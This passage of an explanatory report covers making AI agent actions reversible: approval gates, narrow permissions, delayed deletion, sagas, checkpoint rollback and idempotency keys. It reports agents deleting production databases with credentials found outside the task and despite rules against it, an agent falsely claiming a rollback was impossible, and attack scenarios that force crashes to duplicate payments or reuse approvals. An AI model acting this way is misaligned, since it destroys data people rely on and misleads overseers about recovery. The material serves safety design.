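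Kang and colleagues' search produces a specific reason for each refusal, so an engineer can see which step had no inverse and perhaps add one.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

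The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. This required a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane says that PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used the token to send a single deletion request, which Railway's software carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and the deletion took nine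 seconds.

The volume also held its own backups, and wiping a volume deletes them, according to Railway documentation that Crane quotes. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could still find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

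Accounts of the permanent damage differ mainly because some end before the data was recovered. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that PocketOS had permanently lost three months of data. But on Sunday, Crane posted that Railway had recovered it. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Abdelwahab says the customer was running again "with all their data", while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says more cautiously that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". Reports of a permanent loss are therefore out of date, although the claim that every record came back rests on Railway's word.

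Railway could do this because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. The earlier state still existed, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore it, so on the five-class scale the deletion was hard to recover rather than irreversible. For more than 30 hours, nobody could tell Crane which it was. Restoring the data also couldn't undo what had happened at the rental counters on Saturday. Any bookings the firms had since entered into the three-month-old copy would have needed merging with the recovered data, like the colleague's paragraph in the file experiment.

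Much of the publicity concerned what Crane called the agent's confession. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation may be right, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The model generated it after the event, in the same way as any other text, so it isn't a record of what produced the deletion request. An apology that lists the rules is also a likely answer to a question about breaking them.

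ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which draws on a screen-sharing session with Crane, makes the same point and recommends session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but its advice is sound. A log can show, for example, whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it deleted the volume. An agent's statements about recovery deserve the same caution. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how an agent at the coding platform Replit told a user that rolling back a deleted database was impossible, but the rollback worked.

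### Asking a person first

One safeguard is to have a person approve any action that would be hard to undo. Crane argues that the agent must not be able to give this approval itself. Having to type DELETE into a box may stop a careless person, but an agent can type it too, so the request has to reach someone through a separate channel, such as a text message.

The content of an approval request matters as much as how it is delivered. If the agent had asked Crane for permission to "delete the staging volume," he would quite likely have agreed, because the question would have contained the agent's own mistake. A safer request would use information from the hosting provider to show which service uses the volume, when its data last changed and what will happen to the backups.

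To estimate how often such a system would interrupt people, Waghmare and Sufi counted the actions their approval gate would have paused in 2,158 recorded runs of agents handling customer service and office tasks. The gate is a program that holds an action until someone allows it. By default, it requires approval for any action classed as compensable or harder to undo. It also treats sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

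In the 1,209 harmless runs, where no attacker had interfered, the gate made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run and more than one for every five tool calls. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption. The agent failed in the remaining 439 harmless runs, so some of the requests presumably concerned real mistakes.

The five classes didn't reduce the number of interruptions. The table compares the gate with two cruder rules and also gives the share of harmful actions each rule would have paused in runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent.

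| Rule | Requests in harmless runs | Harmful actions paused |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before the most serious actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before any change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| The gate | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The gate's perfect score, 11 above the second rule's, depends on treating an agent's web page fetches as a possible way for data to leak. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reading, the gate paused 18 of the 29, the same as the second rule. The 29 cases include only those where the researchers could tie a successful attack to a particular action. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a newer agent might take different steps.

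No person answered these requests, so the replay can't show how frequent interruptions affect attention. At 20 seconds each, reading all 1,904 would take about ten and a half hours. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching suggests that people would start approving requests without reading them long before the end. Some users may stop looking at all. In a comment under the Tom's Hardware article, one reader claims that a new generation of programmers set their agents to confirm everything automatically.

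Asking for approval less often could therefore stop more mistakes. In an example with invented figures, agents take ten harmful actions a day. If they ask for approval 1,000 times and a tired reviewer catches 20% of the harmful actions, the reviewer stops two. If they ask only about the 100 actions that are hardest to undo, including eight of the harmful ones, an alert reviewer who catches 60% stops about five. The real catch rates are unknown, and they matter more than the number of requests.

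A budget can replace many of the requests for approval of compensable actions. A company might let its agents issue refunds of up to 50 euros each, to a total of 1,000 euros a day, and have them ask a person about anything beyond that. All the agents have to share one budget, because 200 agents with separate budgets could refund up to 200,000 euros a day.

### Narrower permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups

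Permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. PocketOS had given its agent written rules against guessing and against destructive commands, and the agent sent the deletion request anyway. ServiceNow calls such rules "advice, not enforcement". If the token had allowed only changes to web addresses, Railway's software would have refused the request, whatever the agent wrote or did before sending it.

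Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. They seem to mean different kinds of limit. The tokens Abdelwahab describes work only in a certain workspace, project or environment, whereas Crane wanted to limit the operations a token allows. A token for staging alone couldn't have deleted a production volume. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses for its live service, only a limit on operations would have helped.

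Narrowing an agent's own permissions isn't enough if it can reach other credentials. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. In practice an agent has the permissions of every password and token it can read, so companies have to keep these out of ordinary files. Narrow permissions also make agents fail more often on legitimate work, which tempts people to widen them again.

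Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake and restore the data. The software hides it at once but keeps it for a set period. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that customers deleted through its website, but the older route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to all volume deletions and to the backups. Replit's *October 31, 2025* (2025) release notes also list the ability to restore deleted databases as a new feature.

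A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a two-day delay would have been enough. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the first person to need it comes in at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. The delay must also apply to the action the agent takes. Keeping a deleted volume for 48 hours doesn't help if the agent leaves the volume in place and empties the database inside it.

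When the delay has run out or never applied, the company needs a backup that the agent couldn't reach. The backup needs its own storage and password, so that no single request or stolen token can destroy both the data and its copy. Any changes made since the last usable backup are lost unless someone can rebuild them from other records. For PocketOS, that would have been three months of bookings. By testing its backups in advance, PocketOS would have learned how little it could restore without Railway's help.

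Later incidents suggest that customers can't count on a rescue like the one at PocketOS. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In July 2026 a Railway customer complained in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) that Railway's own agent had wiped a database with no backup. Railway replied automatically that it can't restore data after user actions, including those the agent takes on a user's behalf.

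Backups can't undo a sent email or a payment, so a system has to delay these actions to leave time to catch mistakes. Email software can hold each message for ten minutes, and a company can have its bank send all the day's payments at 6 p.m. If a clerk notices at noon that the invoice agents have been writing euros instead of dollars, that day's payments haven't gone out yet, and a program can cancel them.

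## How a half-finished workflow is rolled back

A program can cancel the day's unsent payments because nothing has left the company yet. A workflow is harder to cancel halfway through, when a supplier has already accepted an order and a courier has accepted a booking.

Databases solve a smaller version of this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that the database carries out completely or not at all. To move $100 between two accounts, the database logs the old balances, subtracts from one account, adds to the other, and then commits the result. If the computer fails before the commit, the database restores the old balances from the log. Until the commit, the database normally stops other programs from using the half-finished transfer, so none of them has acted on it.

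This works because one system controls all the data. A supplier, a courier and a customer's mail server share no such system. Two-phase commit is a method for extending transactions to several systems. A coordinator asks each system to prepare its part, and each then waits for the order to commit or cancel. The supplier would have to set stock aside until another company's agent finished, and if the coordinator crashed, the supplier wouldn't know whether to release it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) cites this kind of blocking as a reason to prefer a looser method for agents.

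### Steps and compensations

The looser method is the saga, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and each step commits as soon as it finishes. Each step also has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ, which offsets it. If every step succeeds, the saga is simply T₁ to Tₙ. If a step fails after the first j have finished, the software runs the compensations for those j steps, starting with the latest:

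**T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁**

A rollback undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. For example, a company should cancel the courier before it returns the goods the courier was going to collect.

A saga leaves traces even after it has been compensated. After a refund, for example, a bank statement shows both the original charge and the refund. Other people can also see and use the result of each step before the saga ends. If an agent buys a shop's last 500 units and returns them an hour later, a customer who found the shelf empty in the meantime may have gone elsewhere.

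### An order for 500 units

In an invented example, a customer asks a company for 50 units of a product. The company's agent orders 500 from a supplier at $10 each, books a courier for a non-refundable $40, and emails the customer that 500 units will arrive on Thursday. The supplier takes back unwanted units for a fee of 15% of their price.

A clerk notices the mistake and works backwards. The clerk emails a correction to the customer, cancels the courier, and returns the 450 surplus units. The return fee is:

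**450 × $10 × 15% = $675**

With the courier, the company loses $715. The customer has still read the first email.

Compensating the whole order would cost more, because the company would return all 500 units for a $750 fee and then order 50 again. It would lose $790, including the courier. To choose the cheaper repair, whoever runs the compensation has to know that the company wanted 50 units.

| When someone finds the error | What is left to undo | Loss |
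|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Nothing; change 500 to 50 | $0 |
| After the order, before the courier | Return 450 units | $675 |
| After the courier, before the email | Cancel the courier and return 450 units | $715 |
| After the email | The same, and send a correction | $715, plus the cost of anything the customer has done since |

The order accounts for 94% of the money lost. Putting the email last gives the clerk more time to stop it, but a check just before the email saves none of the $715. The most valuable check compares the quantity with the customer's request before the agent places the order.

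Compensations can fail too. Suppose the clerk has sent the correction and cancelled the courier when the supplier's returns page stops working. The customer now expects 50 units, no courier is coming to collect them, and the warehouse has 500. Software can keep trying the return if a repeated request doesn't create a second one. If the supplier refuses to take the goods back, someone has to find another compensation, such as selling them elsewhere. Selling the 450 units for $6 each, instead of returning them for $8.50 each after the fee, raises the loss from $675 to $1,800.

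A saga would not have started any of these compensations by itself, because no step failed. The supplier accepted the order for 500 units. A person or a separate check outside the saga has to detect that a step was wrong even though it succeeded.

### Compensation and undo for agents

SagaLLM applies sagas to teams of agents. For each operation, the software records the action that would reverse it and what that action requires. It also records which operations depend on which others. When an operation fails, the software uses these dependencies to find what else to reverse. In Chang and Geng's travel example, the system cancels the related hotel and train because a flight booking fails.

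SagaLLM also uses separate agents, each with a short context, to check the work at critical points. In the example, where nothing triggered the compensations, an agent that compared the order with the customer's original request could spot the extra zero and start them.

The test scenarios include planning a Thanksgiving dinner, where the turkey must be in the oven by 2 p.m. and somebody has to watch it, and replanning a journey to a wedding after a traffic alert. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM kept to such constraints much better than single language models did, particularly after a disruption. But rearranging a plan is far easier than reversing a purchase, so better planning in these scenarios is no evidence that the system can cope with a hotel that refuses a refund.

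Kang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they adapted a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations for the simulated customers they used to test POLAR. It raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and industry, but the two stronger models did worse with it in all three industries. Because the version was simplified, the result is weak evidence about SagaLLM itself, but it suggests that adding compensations to a capable agent can make it perform worse.

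STRATUS, a 2025 system in which agents repair failures in cloud services, can undo failed repairs. Kang and colleagues describe how it treats each attempted repair as a small transaction. The software saves a checkpoint, keeps a stack of the agents' actions, and measures the severity of the failure with a single number, which it uses to decide whether to keep the repair. If it rejects the repair, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack. The designers call their goal transactional no-regression, meaning that a failed repair should leave the service no worse than before.

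This addresses part of Hochstein's worry that agents will keep trying and make an outage worse. The STRATUS paper reports a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on repair problems in the AIOpsLab and ITBench test suites. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

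Cloud repairs are also unusually easy to undo because many of them change settings or restart programs inside one organisation's systems, whereas the agent in the example dealt with a supplier, a courier and a customer. The severity number must reflect the damage. If a repair deletes records that nobody needs until next month, the service may look healthier than before, in which case the deletion will not be undone.

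### Returning the agent to an earlier point

An agent working on files in its own folder doesn't need a compensating action for every step, because software can save the whole folder and restore it later. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes software that saves both the files and the agent's context each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

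The steps before the checkpoint don't run again. The software reads their results from a log, so an email sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out a second time.

The researchers tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 items. Whenever the agent submitted its work, it learned the first item it had failed. A run ended when the work passed every item or failed at the same item five times in a row. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

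| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start again with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was much worse than not rolling back. The agent's context described an earlier state of the work, while the folder still contained everything it had done since. Leaving out the note was also worse than not rolling back, probably because the agent often repeated the attempt that had just failed.

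One task shows why undoing only part of a workflow can work better than restarting it. The task was to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. An agent that carried on without going back repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. The replacements it made later didn't match the originals. An agent that started again recovered the originals each time but lost its library repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting, went back to just before it, and finished the task with its repairs intact.

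The gains were smaller elsewhere. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind completed 51.2% of the tasks, compared with 43.1% for starting again, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. The tests set no limit on time, steps or tokens, so they don't show whether the gains justify the resources that rewinding uses. The agents also had a reliable checklist for detecting errors, whereas an agent that mistakenly orders 500 units just gets a normal order confirmation.

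*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, describes a related method called Rollback-Induced Reflection, or RIR. AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to decide when to go back. In RIR, a second call to the same model reviews the work when the agent asks for it or after four to eight steps. This interval shortens if the work seems to be going badly. If the reviewer decides to go back, the software looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

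After a rollback, RIR's memory keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an explanation of the last failure, but leaves out claims about the current state. In a simulated house, for example, it would keep "the soap is in cabinet 3", which can still be useful, but not "the agent is holding the soap", which is no longer true.

The tests used simulated household chores, simulated science experiments and general questions that need tools. Averaged over the three, RIR beat the best of five other methods by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. On the science tasks, it made about 10 to 13 extra model calls and went back about once per task. With DeepSeek-V3, it completed 76.8% of the science tasks, compared with 70.5% when it kept the memory but didn't go back, and 69.4% when it went back but didn't give the agent the memory.

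Recovery can also do harm. With DeepSeek-V3, the four other correction, search or rollback methods all had lower average success rates than no recovery method. The worst, an earlier rollback method called GA-Rollback, averaged 47.7%, compared with 62.9% for no recovery. Rolling back at the wrong moment throws away good work and uses up the limited number of steps.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a checkpoint can't retract a sent email. When an action can't be undone, RIR's rule that memory should leave out claims about the current state after a rollback becomes dangerous. For example, the memory would leave out "500 units are on order" even though the supplier still has the order.

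### When the agent goes back and the payment doesn't

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent to a checkpoint can lead to a double payment. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank sends the money. The agent then contacts a service for a receipt, and a malformed reply makes it crash. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint before the transfer, so its context contains no sign that it has paid. It pays again with a new reference number, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. If Bob runs the receipt service, he can cause the crash on purpose and repeat it.

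Researchers tested the effect of restoring a checkpoint in a simulated bank, using the coding program Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. Because every run used the same prepared scenario, the results show that restoring a checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

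The bank in the experiment did check for duplicates. The usual method is an idempotency key, a reference that the sender attaches to a request. If the same key arrives again, the server returns its earlier reply without acting again. A conventional program can save the key and resend it, but a language model that writes the key itself may write a different one, and its output can vary between runs even when the randomness setting is zero.

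Ordinary software should therefore create the key and save it outside the checkpoint before the agent sends anything. It can base the key on something that doesn't change, such as "invoice 8841, first payment". A key based on the full text of the request is less safe, because the agent may word the payment note differently the second time.

Keys are useless if the receiving server ignores them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 workflows in which the server carried out a request but its reply never arrived. The models succeeded in 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. Where a model had succeeded normally, it recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time.

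| What the software did after a lost reply | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|
| Simply tried again | 53.3% |
| Tried again and kept its own journal of requests | 51.7% |
| Tried again with idempotency keys | 45.4% |

Only three of the 12 services recognised the keys. On those three there were no duplicates, and every run that had succeeded normally also recovered from the fault. The agent's journal hardly helped, because it recorded what the agent had sent, not whether the server had acted on it. The benchmark deliberately prevented the journal's software from querying the server, so a journal might work much better in a system that allows such queries.

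Frameworks for building agents can cause duplicates as well. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them without any language model, so any repetition came from the frameworks. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a checkpoint doesn't rerun completed work, but Khan found that it did. LangGraph avoided repeating completed work after a pause for human input but repeated it after a crash. In another test, several processes resumed the same paused step at once and nearly all carried out the action, so a manager's approval of one payment could trigger several. Khan worked alone, and the test code was still private when the paper appeared, so other researchers should repeat the tests.

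Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. In another scenario from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. An employee lets the agent delete it, restores the agent to the point after the approval, and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but the server rejected the reused approval when it kept a list of used ones.

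A proposed program called ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent tried to pay Bob $500 again under a new reference, ACRFence would return the old receipt without paying. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment and require an explicit decision to start a new line of work.

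ACRFence has not yet been built or tested, and its comparison could easily go wrong. Two $500 payments to Bob may be duplicates, or they may settle different invoices. A key based on the invoice number would distinguish these cases without a language model.

### Checking before trying again

The same uncertainty arises after a network outage, even if nobody restores a checkpoint. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical hospital agent that orders medical supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but its confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's record still lists the order as "awaiting confirmation". Ordering again could bring a second shipment, but if the supplier had never received the order, doing nothing could leave the hospital short.

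The remedy is reconciliation, which means comparing the agent's records with the supplier's before trying again:

1. List every request without a recorded reply.
2. Look up each one in the supplier's records by its order number.
3. If the supplier has the order, record that and carry on.
4. If it doesn't, check that the hospital still needs the goods and that the approval is still valid, then send the order again with the original key.

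The original key matters because the first request may still be in a queue and could arrive after the supplier has said that no such order exists.

Reconciliation matters more when many agents lose their connection at the same time. If the 200 invoice agents are each waiting for the bank to confirm a payment, and the bank has already accepted half of the payments, retrying them all without checking pays 100 invoices twice. A rush of retries can also overload a service that has just recovered, much as the backlog of traffic froze Microsoft's servers again.

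A blind retry is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an order for 50 units at $10 each has an even chance of having gone through, and the supplier charges 15% to take back a duplicate. Ordering again would waste $75 half the time, or $37.50 on average. That is worth risking if a hospital ward is about to run out and the supplier isn't answering the phone. The same reasoning wouldn't justify repeating a $50,000 transfer to someone who might not return the money.

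Eurasia Review reports that after the Microsoft outage of November 2026, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and some applications closed over the weekend. It reopened them one by one after checks, and they were running again by Monday afternoon. The case didn't involve agents, and residents could still pay at the counter, but a company that lets agents handle all its orders may have no manual alternative.

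### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Outside records matter for undoing an action as well as for repeating one. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission. According to his posts about the project, it still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

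In the case Vanlightly describes, the agent wrongly said a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. The agent's statement about the rollback was therefore probably a guess. Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones, which would have kept the agent's command from reaching the real records.

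Lemkin lost little by testing the claim. If he had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand while a good copy sat in storage. The opposite error could be worse. If an agent reports a full restore after recovering only half of a database, people might not look for the rest until the backup has expired.

A company can test a restore without relying on the agent's report. A program can list the hosting provider's restore points, load the newest into a separate copy, and compare its record count with the last count before the deletion. A person can then inspect a few records before switching over. Similarly, the company can check the return from the 500-unit order by having the supplier confirm that it has received the 450 returned units and issued the refund. The agent's message that it has "processed the return" may mean only that it filled in a form.

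A program that searches for backups can miss one that the customer's account doesn't show, such as the one that saved PocketOS. If it finds no recent backup, someone should call the provider before anyone starts to rebuild the data.
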